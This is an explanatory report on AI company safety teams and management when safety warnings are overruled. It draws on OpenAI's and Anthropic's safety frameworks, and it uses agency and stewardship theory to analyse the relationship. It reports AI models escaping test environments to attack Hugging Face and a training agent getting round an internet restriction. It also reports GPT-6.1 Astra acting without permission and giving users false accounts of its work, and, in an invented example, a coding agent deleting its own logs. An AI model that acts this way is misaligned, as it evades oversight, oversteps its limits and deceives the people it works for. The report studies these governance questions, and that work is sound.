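# What happens between AI safety teams and management when safety warnings are repeatedly overruled

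## What does a safety team do, and what counts as overruling it?

An AI company's safety team looks for dangers in the models the company builds and advises on whether to train them further or release them. The executives who make up management decide on training, release and resources, and they answer to a board of directors. The safety team gives a warning when it reports a danger and advises delaying, changing or stopping something. Management overrules the team when it knows of the warning and decides not to follow the advice. Overruling a team once is ordinary business, but doing so repeatedly may change what staff bother to report and how carefully executives read it.

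Safety teams do roughly four kinds of work, though companies divide it differently. Capability testers measure the worst a model could do, alone or in the wrong hands, such as writing a working cyberattack or guiding a novice through making a pathogen. OpenAI announced a team for this research, called Preparedness, in a statement for the 2023 UK AI Safety Summit. It already had a team called Safety Systems, which worked on making new models safe before and after release. Two years later, the company was looking for a head of preparedness to lead the technical strategy behind its rules on severe risks, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025).

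A red team deliberately attacks or misuses a system to find its faults before others do. Companies also hire outsiders for this. OpenAI reported in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that, before launching GPT-4o, it gave more than 100 external red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, several months' access to successive snapshots of the model. These outsiders are not part of the safety team, so someone on staff has to bring their findings into the launch decision. Alignment researchers study whether a model does what its developers intend, including when it could do otherwise without being caught. Product safeguard staff build refusals, filters and monitors meant to prevent malicious users from misusing a capable model.

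These jobs produce different kinds of warnings. A red teamer can usually demonstrate the failure. An alignment researcher may have only a tendency that appeared in an artificial test, which an executive can more easily dismiss. A safeguard engineer's warning may be only a request for three more weeks.

### From a test result to a release decision

The path of a warning is easiest to follow in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the company's rules for severe risks, meaning those that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. OpenAI sets two thresholds in each area. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing danger and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at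 the Critical threshold creates a new kind of danger and needs safeguards during development as well. Warnings about less severe or different harms are handled outside the framework. For example, OpenAI removed persuasion from this version.

Suppose a tester finds that a new model can discover and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended software. The result goes into a Capabilities Report, along with scores from automated tests and any observations that affect how to read them. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of company leaders from several departments. The group can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend safeguards, conclude that it has not and recommend nothing further, or ask for a "deep dive", such as tests by human experts or outside evaluators. The group also judges how good the tests were, so it doesn't decide on scores alone. It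 can therefore reject the tester's concern before management hears it.

If the group finds that the model has crossed the threshold, staff compile a second document, the Safeguards Report. It describes how the harm could occur, the controls against each route to harm, the evidence that those controls work, the remaining risk and the limits of the information. The group may then recommend release, request more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and recommend stronger ones or a more restricted launch. The tester's result becomes a warning from the advisory group only if the group finds the safeguards insufficient or asks for a delay. OpenAI says the group will try to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", so the advice that reaches management may already include some compromise with the launch plan.

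The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision on release and on accepting any remaining risk. The same person or office appoints the advisory group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair. Management can also act without the group, and OpenAI states explicitly that the group cannot "filibuster". The group therefore lacks blocking authority, which is the formal right to stop a decision until someone meets a condition or a higher body overrides the stop.

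At least on paper, the board can reverse a decision or order a different course, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports from management. But under the framework, rejected recommendations don't automatically go to the committee, so it has to notice them or hear about them from someone.

OpenAI commits to documenting the reports that reach the advisory group, along with the group's decision and reasoning. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the recommendation, within limits for sensitive information. For major releases, the company also promises to publish the reasoning behind its decision. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The second framework also commits the company to writing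 a justification of why the remaining risks are acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. Neither framework commits management to telling the advisory group why it departed from a recommendation. Someone reading the published reasoning could learn why a model was released without learning that the group had advised against it.

These rules are changing. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, after one of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two weeks later, OpenAI was still using the framework's thresholds. It had first judged that a model called Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that, after more tests,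 the company concluded that Astra did reach it.

OpenAI has since moved safety decisions earlier in development. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) described one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. A warning can therefore concern a training run as well as a launch. The Safety Advisory Group's role in these reviews is less clear, since the company wrote only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group.

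### How other companies route the same advice

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, the company's specialists draft a Risk Report every three to six months on all its public models and some internal ones, with extra analyses if a much more capable model arrives in between. Colleagues criticise the draft. The report and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what follows for training and release. The policy has no stated rule for what happens if they disagree. They must then send the decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees with a say in who sits on the board. At least 200 employees see the final report without redactions.

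If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by marginal risk, the claim that its models add little to the dangers other companies' models already pose, the board and the Trust must approve the report as well as the two officers. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request an outside review, according to Anthropic's list of changes. The main difference from OpenAI is that Anthropic's board receives the internal criticism along with the decision, whereas OpenAI's committee has to ask for it.

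Google DeepMind relied more on committees. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, since revised, internal councils reviewed and approved the response when a model reached an alert threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists conditions for halting development and some form of internal and external oversight among the features common across the industry. Having such procedures does not guarantee that they protect unwelcome advice in practice.

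### Five things that feel like being overruled

Suppose the cyber team advises management to delay the release for four weeks, until a monitor for attack-writing passes its tests, and then to limit initial access to vetted customers. The team could feel overruled in at least five ways, some worse than others.

Management might reject the advice and give reasons, for example that the existing monitor catches most attempts and that customers can get the same capability elsewhere. The staff may disagree, but they know what management believes and therefore what evidence might change its mind.

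Or management might reject the advice without saying so, and the model ships on the planned date. The public is exposed to the same risk as before, but the team is worse off because it cannot tell whether management found the evidence weak, thought four weeks too expensive, or never read the report. The team can't even be sure it was overruled, since strictly speaking management can only overrule a warning it knows about.

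With partial adoption, management limits access but keeps the release date. Executives will probably remember this as taking the advice, while the staff will probably remember it as losing the argument. Who is right depends on how much the monitor would have added to vetting. If vetting keeps out nearly everyone who would misuse the model, management gets most of the safety without a delay, but if the monitor was meant to catch the people whom vetting misses, much of the danger remains.

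Deferral until after launch is harder to classify. Management may agree that the monitor is needed but schedule it for next quarter. This may be sensible when a harm builds slowly and the company can undo it. It is a poor response to the dangers in OpenAI's framework, because one of the criteria for tracking a danger there is that its harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Deferring a safeguard against such a danger amounts to refusing it for as long as the model is out without it.

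Finally, the timetable may leave no time to test, so the team has no findings about the model and no warning about it to be overruled. The team can still warn about the timetable itself, and if management hears that warning and keeps the date, it has overruled the team in the full sense. Otherwise, the schedule has only limited which warnings were possible. Time pressure does affect testing at OpenAI, which gave the faster pace of its releases as a reason to rely on automated tests that it can run often, supported by slower expert studies. A rushed test leaves a thin report on file, perhaps with a note on its limitations, but no rejected recommendation. A count of rejected recommendations would therefore miss these cases, and might well miss the deferrals too.

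### One refusal and many

Staff learn little from a single refusal, because management may have had better information or made a one-off mistake. After six refusals, they can start to guess how strong a warning must be for management to accept it and whether the stated reasons are the real ones, and they write the seventh warning with the earlier answers in mind. Management can also look back at the team's warnings and at what happened after it ignored them. A run of refusals does not by itself show which side is mistaken, because the warnings may all have been weak enough to deserve refusal. Refusing six different warnings also differs from refusing the same warning six times, where much depends on whether the team brought anything new.

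Repeated overruling also increases the total risk. Suppose management accepts a 1 per cent chance of a serious accident on each of ten releases, and the chances are independent. Each decision looks tolerable on its own, but nobody decided to accept the combined probability of at least one accident, which is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent.

A procedure that reviews each release separately can easily miss risk that accumulates across releases. Under OpenAI's framework, the advisory group assesses each deployment in turn, although it can also recommend longer-term changes. Its members serve one-year terms, so unless management reappoints them, the people who remember the earlier refusals may be the testers lower in the organization. Anthropic's Risk Reports must assess overall risk and review some earlier decisions, so they at least provide a place to record the accumulated risk.

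### Why overruling is not in itself a failure

Management has to weigh the money and computing power that safeguards require, and the risk that delay will let competitors get ahead, while a safety team does not. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI presented its pause in training and evaluating its most capable models as a choice that put it at a competitive disadvantage, made without knowing whether other laboratories kept to comparable standards.

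Anthropic makes a stronger claim, that a careful company that stops alone may make the world less safe by leaving the least careful companies to set the pace. This argument could be used to excuse nearly any release, and both companies limit its use. Anthropic requires approval from its board and the Trust. OpenAI allows itself to relax safeguards in response to a rival only if doing so does not meaningfully increase overall risk, if it publicly acknowledges the change and if it stays more protective than the rival. Even so, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that Anthropic can use its reports to call industry-wide risk unacceptably high and still decide to proceed.

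Some warnings are wrong, and a careful company will knowingly produce more of them. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it had no direct evidence that they had but could not rule it out. This is prudent, but it guarantees some false alarms. Tests can also underestimate a model's abilities, and OpenAI regards any single measurement of them as a lower bound. Safety staff also disagree with one another. If the red team wants a delay and the safeguard engineers think the filter is ready, management has to overrule one of them. A year without incident after launch does not prove who was right, because a real danger may have had only, say, a one-in-fifty chance of causing harm in that time.

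Under OpenAI's two frameworks, management may overrule the advisory group on whether the safeguards are good enough and release the model, but it breaks the rules if it agrees that the remaining risk is unacceptable and releases the model anyway. Employees can find it hard to tell which has happened, since an executive who wants to release a model has an incentive to judge the risk acceptable. Any OpenAI employee who suspects a breach, or who objects to how the company is applying the framework, can raise it through an internal policy, and the company undertakes to investigate possible breaches.

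## What has happened at AI companies when safety staff objected?

Most of the public evidence about overruled safety staff concerns OpenAI, which may reflect how often its employees talk to reporters as much as how its executives behave. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee who now runs a research nonprofit, blames OpenAI in particular for poor security and sloppy training, but adds that other AI companies are not much better. The evidence also varies in strength. In one case the company published the testers' doubts, in another a newspaper read the emails, and in others the only witnesses are anonymous.

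### The Superalignment team, 2023 to 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike. The team was to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much cleverer than themselves. OpenAI promised to give the team, over those four years, 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023.

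The promise is documented, but its meaning is less clear. The 20 per cent applied to the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023. If the company's supply later quadrupled, the team's share would have fallen to 5 per cent of the new total even if OpenAI kept the promise in full. It was also unclear whether the team should get its share from the start or might have to wait until the fourth year for most of it.

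Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and that the team's budget never came near 20 per cent. Leike said part of this publicly in posts on X days after resigning. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for computing power. He also wrote that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's priorities for some time, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

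Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, then defended its record in a joint statement. Neither reply included figures for the computing power. OpenAI broke up the team that month, less than a year into its planned four years, and told Bloomberg that it was integrating its members more deeply into its other research. Leike joined Anthropic.

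Refusing a request for computing power does its damage earlier than rejecting a warning, because it shrinks the research that warnings come from. Such a refusal is also harder to interpret, since every team at an AI company wants more processors than it gets. Sutskever had voted with the board to dismiss Altman in November 2023, and Altman was back within days. The team's later troubles may owe as much to that falling-out as to anyone's opinion of its research. Leike's account is the best evidence that management overruled the team's advice, but he was a party to the dispute.

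### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users noticed that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In a review published on 2 May, the company disclosed that some of its expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off. They had not specifically warned of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

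The automated tests and a trial with a small number of users both had good results. OpenAI considered holding the update back based only on the testers' impressions, but launched it because users had liked the model. It later called this the wrong decision. The review did not name the people who made the decision.

No other refusal is better documented, because the company reported it against its own interest. It is also a mild case, since a feeling that something is off barely counts as a warning, and an executive could reasonably have trusted a favourable trial over it. But the trial could not show whether the testers were right. People tend to like a model that flatters them, at least for a while, so they would be expected to approve of it either way. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, so nobody could quantify the testers' unease either.

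OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the measurements looked good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing. These commitments strengthened the testers' position, at least in stated policy. The Preparedness Framework would not have helped them, because it does not cover flattery.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

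Some months before July 2026, two OpenAI employees told top executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face and other organisations. The New York Times read the messages and reported the exchange in late September, in an article DT Next reprinted as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*.

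Documents support the account of the exchange, although outsiders know it only through a newspaper that discloses it is suing OpenAI over copyright. Other parts of the story have weaker support. Unnamed employees said that no extra security followed, and that colleagues had raised similar worries for months but the company brushed them aside or acted too slowly each time. The newspaper did not name the executives who replied. Staff told it that Brockman and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the daily decisions on security, and that Altman was not closely involved.

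OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company took every report seriously, had internal channels for safety issues and had slowed some development. He conceded "a need to move faster". His published reply did not dispute the emails.

Of the cases here, this one comes closest to overruling in the full sense. The employees described a danger and what was missing, and the executives, who had read the message, gave the release date as their reason. As far as has been reported, they did not argue that the danger was small.

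It also matters how hard it would have been to grant the two employees' request. OpenAI later tested the safeguards that its public products had at the time of the attack and concluded that they would have prevented it. If so, the company already had a remedy and was not using it on its own experiments. This supports the employees' case, but not decisively, because the conclusion is OpenAI's own and nobody has published exactly what monitoring they wanted.

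Some outside researchers, who gave their names, describe a similar reception. The security company Hacktron told OpenAI in July that it had found a way into the company's systems. Stuckey wrote in a shared channel that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths, but later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. A report of a serious flaw from Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, which studies security and privacy risks, stalled in the official programme until he wrote to Stuckey and to friends at the company, who all responded. OpenAI then fixed the flaw. Wardle's experience suggests that OpenAI's handling of a warning depended partly on whom the sender knew. These researchers were not safety staff, however, and management never overruled them in the sense that matters here.

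Five people told Reuters that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns with the company's leaders and board since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, according to a report carried by NDTV (*OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*). Three people said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes, or closed environments, where researchers test new models. OpenAI says that it now does. A spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said that the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme is working.

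Some of the staff left these conversations believing that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. Their belief is understandable if management usually answered them by talking about speed. But executives who sincerely thought the risk was remote would also have refused, and the staff's conclusion about motives rests on unnamed people's memories of what they thought at the time.

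### The Preparedness team

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July, only weeks after the Hugging Face attack. The company reportedly did so as part of a "streamlining" process (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). OpenAI denied the report the next day. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the team still existed and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

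The two accounts differ less than the headlines. In both, senior staff are in charge of separate subjects, and the dispute is over whether this still amounts to a team. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, argued that no single team now had the whole picture. Her article came out before she had asked OpenAI for comment, and her outlet later admitted that it should have asked first. OpenAI's reply suggests that Jain, at least, can see the whole picture.

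No one has reported that management rejected a warning from the team, so this reorganisation is not a case of overruling. People have read it as one because of the timing, because several safety leaders had recently left, and because the Superalignment team had ended in much the same way, with assurances that its work would continue elsewhere. A reorganisation can still weaken advice by scattering the people who remember earlier refusals.

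### Objections to less readable models

Current reasoning models write out many of their intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Staff can read these steps to find out what a model is trying to do, and OpenAI's researchers used them to investigate how hundreds of agents had worked together against Hugging Face. During the summer of 2026, workers at several AI companies discussed new designs that would let a model think for longer while writing down less of its reasoning.

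By August, OpenAI safety researcher Mikita Balesni and some colleagues had written a proposal for companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot see. Balesni told the Wall Street Journal that he had discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, according to the Hindustan Times version of the Journal's report, *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

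It is unclear what management decided. On 1 September the technology site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful and revealed less of its thinking. Jakub Pachocki, by then chief scientist, called the report "confused", but said that he too worried about a race towards models that nobody could monitor. OpenAI's research leaders agree with Balesni and his colleagues that the whole industry, including OpenAI, has to commit itself. This agreement in principle lets each company wait for the others, and the staff who raised the objection may find it hard to distinguish from a deferral.

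The same researchers disagreed with management about outside scrutiny. After the attack, OpenAI let METR investigate, and Tomek Korbak, another safety researcher, worried that METR would see too little. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep the company's intellectual property out of view. OpenAI compromised on a limited inquiry and put Korbak on the team that worked with METR.

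OpenAI dismissed both men and a third researcher, Jasmine Wang, in October over their handling of sensitive information, which they dispute. Korbak, Wang and Balesni still say in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that until the dismissals employees "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly". This is compatible with the complaints about security, because a company can let its staff object freely and still keep to its schedule.

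### The pauses and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Warnings seemed to have more effect after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, although Astra had played no part in the attack. During the pause, it improved the isolation of its training systems, extended monitoring and raised its standards for alignment. It then resumed smaller experiments under stricter controls. It delayed larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted the biggest on 28 August.

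On 7 August, OpenAI slowed Astra's release because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It also introduced isolated test environments and began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). These measures sound much like what the two employees had asked for months earlier.

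Altman said publicly that the company acted because it had always said it would if it felt that capabilities were outrunning safety and alignment. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic, which had said a few days before that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Outsiders cannot tell from this which company was listening more closely to its safety staff, because Anthropic's staff may have agreed that the safeguards were enough.

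OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, with limits on its most advanced cyber abilities. It justified the release with results from decoy tests, which it had built from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did.

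The controls in training soon failed. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around a restriction on internet access and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any other work in which they used tools, until it had better precautions. An automated alarm and a visible failure led to this second pause. Nobody has reported that any staff member advised against restarting in August.

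Then, on 28 September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. This was a different model from the one in the training incident. Internal tests had found that it sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave users false accounts of what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. Jain said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on telling users about its work. By shelving it, OpenAI also held back an improvement that customers would presumably have liked, because the model was less inclined to give up on difficult tasks.

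This is the clearest public case of safety advice prevailing at OpenAI. The New York Times attributes the decision to concerns raised by the company's researchers, the head of safety systems explained it, and the company gave up a launch scheduled for the following month. Nobody has described the internal discussion. Management may have wanted to release the model and yielded, or it may have seen the results and agreed at once, in which case the advice met little resistance. Giving up the launch was also easier than it looks, since OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market.

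### Did warnings gain weight only after the summer?

Before July, OpenAI executives refused a request for more monitoring because of a release date. One person told Reuters that an executive, Thibault Sottiaux, later moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on security. By the end of September, executives had given up a release.

AI companies had sometimes chosen caution before the attack on Hugging Face, too. In July 2025, OpenAI delayed an open-weight model, one that anybody can download and run, to allow more safety work. Aidan Clark, who led the project, said the model was "phenomenal" but that the company's bar for such a release was high, according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. In June 2026, before the attack, Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos, its most cyber-capable model, and one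 of its product heads called the company "deliberately more conservative" about it. Nobody has reported that an internal warning led to either decision, so neither shows that safety staff persuaded management.

OpenAI attributes the two-week training pause to the attack, but Astra's delay also had a second cause. Even without the attack, a model that might be at the Critical threshold would have called for extra precautions during development. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first time a leading laboratory publicly slowed a model because of its cyber abilities. But no OpenAI model had come so close to the threshold before, so there is no earlier refusal in the same position to compare it with.

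Management was also under pressure from its own employees. Korbak and colleagues report that 394 OpenAI staff signed a petition for slower development. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more of the company's researchers would have left without the August pause, though this is an outsider's guess. If he is right, the executives may have been responding to the threat of departures rather than to the content of the warnings.

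The harder problem is that the warnings changed. In the spring, employees could say only that something might go wrong in tests that nobody was watching closely enough. By August they could point to an attack that had happened, and in September to tests that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed. An executive who demanded the same amount of proof in March and September would have rejected the first warning and accepted the last. The record therefore fits equally well with a management that learned to take its safety staff more seriously and one that has always acted on demonstrated failures and seldom on anything less.

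A warning from after July could distinguish these readings if it had no accident or failed test behind it and would have been expensive to follow. The closest case is the objection to less readable models, where the leaders have so far agreed with the staff but have not publicly given anything up. This is weak evidence for the second reading, because it is only one case and an agreement between rival companies takes longer to arrange than a postponed launch.

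### Why nobody can compute a rate of overruling

These cases can't be used to estimate, even roughly, how often management rejects safety advice. When management quietly accepts a warning, the public rarely finds out. Staff might repair a filter and delay the launch by a week, and no one would have a reason to call a reporter. Companies announce some of the warnings they acted on, but they choose which ones. Refusals become public mainly when an employee is unhappy enough to talk or when something has gone wrong.

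Outsiders can't tell from public cases how often a company refuses safety warnings, because they don't know how likely refused and heeded warnings are to be disclosed. Suppose a company receives 100 warnings, heeds 80 and refuses 20. If half the refusals and one in 20 of the heeded warnings become public, outsiders see ten refusals and four heeded warnings, and conclude that management usually refuses. Suppose a second company, with more discreet staff, heeds 20 warnings and refuses 80. If one in eight of its refusals leaks and it publicises one in five of the warnings it heeds, outsiders again see ten and four, although it refuses four times as many warnings as the first. The chances of disclosure probably differ between companies and from year to year.

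For the same reason, OpenAI's prominence in these cases does not show that it overrules its staff more often than its rivals do. It had the most known incidents, which gave reporters reason to investigate and employees reason to talk.

The public record also overrepresents refusals in which the safety staff were right. The emails about monitoring became news because an attack followed. Had the models stayed inside their test environments, the emails and the reply would have looked like an ordinary disagreement about a schedule, and probably no newspaper would have printed them. Overruled warnings that turned out to be false alarms are missing for the same reason. The record may therefore make safety teams look more accurate, and their managers more foolish, than they are.

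## Are safety staff agents to be monitored or stewards to be trusted?

The public cases show what some safety staff and executives did, but seldom what each side believed about the other's motives. An executive who rejects a warning may think the team exaggerated the danger to protect itself, or that it was honestly trying to help. Two theories of delegation start from these assumptions. According to agency theory, the party that does the work (the agent) has different interests from the party that delegates it (the principal), so the principal has to monitor the agent and offer incentives. According to stewardship theory, some subordinates identify with the organisation's purpose and serve it best when their superiors trust them. Both theories grew out of arguments about chief executives and shareholders, so they need some adjustment to fit a safety team and its managers.

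### The agency account

*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) defines an agency relationship as a contract under which a principal engages an agent to perform a service and gives the agent some power to decide. If both parties want the most for themselves, the agent will probably not always act in the principal's interest. To reduce this problem, the principal can pay for monitoring, which here includes budget limits, pay policies and operating rules as well as observation. The agent can pay for bonding, meaning guarantees of good conduct. Some of the agent's decisions will still differ from those that would be best for the principal, and the loss this causes is called the residual loss. Agency costs are the sum of monitoring costs, bonding costs and the residual loss.

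For a safety team, monitoring might mean having a second group rerun its tests. The team could bond itself by writing down, before it sees any results, which scores would lead it to ask for a delay. The residual loss would include needless delays and dangers the team missed because it preferred to work on something more interesting. Jensen and Meckling analysed only owners and top managers. They thought the same problem arose at every level of a firm but was harder to analyse lower down, where contracts are more varied and less explicit.

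Safety staff can be self-interested in this sense without being lazy or greedy. A researcher who wants to be known for catching dangers, and who isn't held responsible for lost sales, has an interest in recommending delay.

*Agency Theory* (Eisenhardt, 1989), a review of the theory and the evidence for it, gives the example of a scientist who works on a personal project on company time, which management can't detect because the research is too complex. Many executives must be equally unable to tell what their alignment researchers are doing. Eisenhardt distinguishes contracts that pay for behaviour, such as a salary, from contracts that pay for outcomes, such as a commission. Neither suits safety work very well. Outcome contracts are less attractive when results are slow, shared or hard to measure, and much of what a good safety team produces is accidents that don't happen. Accidents also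 depend on attackers and luck, so paying by outcome would make the team bear risks it can't control. Behaviour contracts work best when management can specify good work in advance, but nobody can list beforehand the tests that will find an unknown fault.

An agency theorist would therefore probably advise management to keep paying salaries and spend more on finding out what the team does. Eisenhardt expects a principal to judge an agent better over a long relationship. A company that keeps breaking up its safety teams loses some of what it has learned about judging their work.

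Eisenhardt's review also covers the case where the two sides' goals don't conflict. The agent then behaves as the principal would like, with or without monitoring. Agency theorists treat this as a special case, but stewardship theorists think it is common enough to need its own theory.

### The stewardship account

The early dispute was over whether one person should be both chief executive and chair of the board. Agency theorists wanted two people, so that the board could protect shareholders from the executive. Donaldson and Davis, in *Stewardship Theory or Agency Theory* (1991), argued the opposite, that shareholders do best when one person holds both posts. They reasoned that an executive who already wants to do the job well gains more from clear authority than from a supervisor. For a safety team, this would mean asking whether the team has the access and resources to do its work before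 asking who monitors it.

In *Toward a Stewardship Theory of Management*, Davis, Schoorman and Donaldson (1997) tried to reconcile the two theories by working out when each applies. Their steward also pursues what he values, but he gets more satisfaction from serving the organisation than from serving himself. He prefers to cooperate even when his interests and the organisation's differ.

Three psychological factors make a person more likely to act as a steward. Stewards are motivated by achievement and the work itself, while agents are motivated by pay and promotion. Stewards also identify with the organisation and take its failures personally. They respond more to personal power, which comes from expertise and respect, than to the power to reward and punish that comes with a position.

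The other three factors are situational: whether managers involve subordinates in decisions or control them, whether the surrounding culture is collectivist or individualist, and whether people accept large differences in power as normal (high power distance) or not (low power distance). Stewardship does better with involvement, collectivism and low power distance. Krzeminska and Zeyen (2016), in *A Stewardship Cost Perspective on the Governance of Delegation Relationships*, note that researchers have paid much less attention to the situational factors than to the psychological ones.

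Repeated overruling mainly affects a safety researcher's situation. She may be just as devoted to the work after being overruled six times as she was before, but by then she has good reason to doubt that management involves her in its decisions.

### Four possible relationships

In Davis and colleagues' model, the principal decides whether to treat the subordinate as an agent or a steward, and the subordinate decides which to be. Their characters, the situation and their expectations of each other all influence these choices. With management as the principal and a safety team as the subordinate, the outcomes are as follows.

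| | The team acts as a steward | The team acts as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Management treats it as a steward** | Both trust each other, and performance can be highest | The team takes advantage, and management feels betrayed |
| **Management treats it as an agent** | Management takes advantage, and the team feels frustrated and betrayed | Both protect themselves, which keeps potential losses low |

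Davis and colleagues compare the choice to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. A real steward would rather cooperate with someone who cooperates, so the comparison isn't exact. The steward's choice depends on how likely the other side is to cooperate.

As an invented example, suppose the relationship is worth 4 to the team if it and management trust each other as stewards, and 2 if both protect themselves. The team gets 3 if it protects itself while management trusts it, and 0 if it trusts management while management protects itself. If p is the probability that management will trust the team, trusting has an expected value of 4p and self-protection has one of 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Trusting is better only if p is above two-thirds. A team of sincere stewards can therefore still decide to protect itself if its confidence in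 management falls below that level.

### Three refusals

Suppose a company is developing a coding agent that runs commands on the company's servers, and the safety team finds that the agent deleted the logs of what it had done in 3 of 200 test runs. The team advises delaying the release by a week to copy the logs somewhere the agent can't reach. It also reports that a fault in the test may explain one of the three cases. Management releases the agent on schedule and doesn't reply.

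The team began 90 per cent confident that management treated it as a steward. Suppose it thinks a trusting management would refuse 3 in 10 warnings without explanation, and a distrustful one 8 in 10. The refusal then multiplies the team's starting odds of 9 to 1 by three-eighths, which lowers its confidence to 77 per cent. That is still above two-thirds, so the team keeps acting as a steward and works out a quicker fix, which would take two days.

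In the next version, the agent deletes its logs in 8 runs. The team offers the two-day fix and asks why management ignored the first warning. An executive answers that the date is fixed. No customer has complained about the last release, and the question sounds to her as if the team is building a case against her. She asks a product manager to sit in on the team's tests. The team's confidence falls to 56 per cent.

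The third version deletes logs in 11 runs. The team now asks for three weeks because it expects the executive to bargain. It leaves out its doubts about the test and copies in the legal department. The product manager tells the executive that two days would be enough. She rejects the advice and orders the team to clear future test plans with her. The team starts keeping its own record of every conversation. By now the team's confidence is 32 per cent.

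In three releases, the team and the executive moved from the top left of the table to the bottom right. For most of that time the team was the betrayed steward, but by the end the executive could truthfully say that it had padded its request and that her supervision had exposed the padding. Someone who studied the company only after the third refusal would think the case confirmed agency theory. Over those releases the fault had become more frequent, and fixing it would have taken two days.

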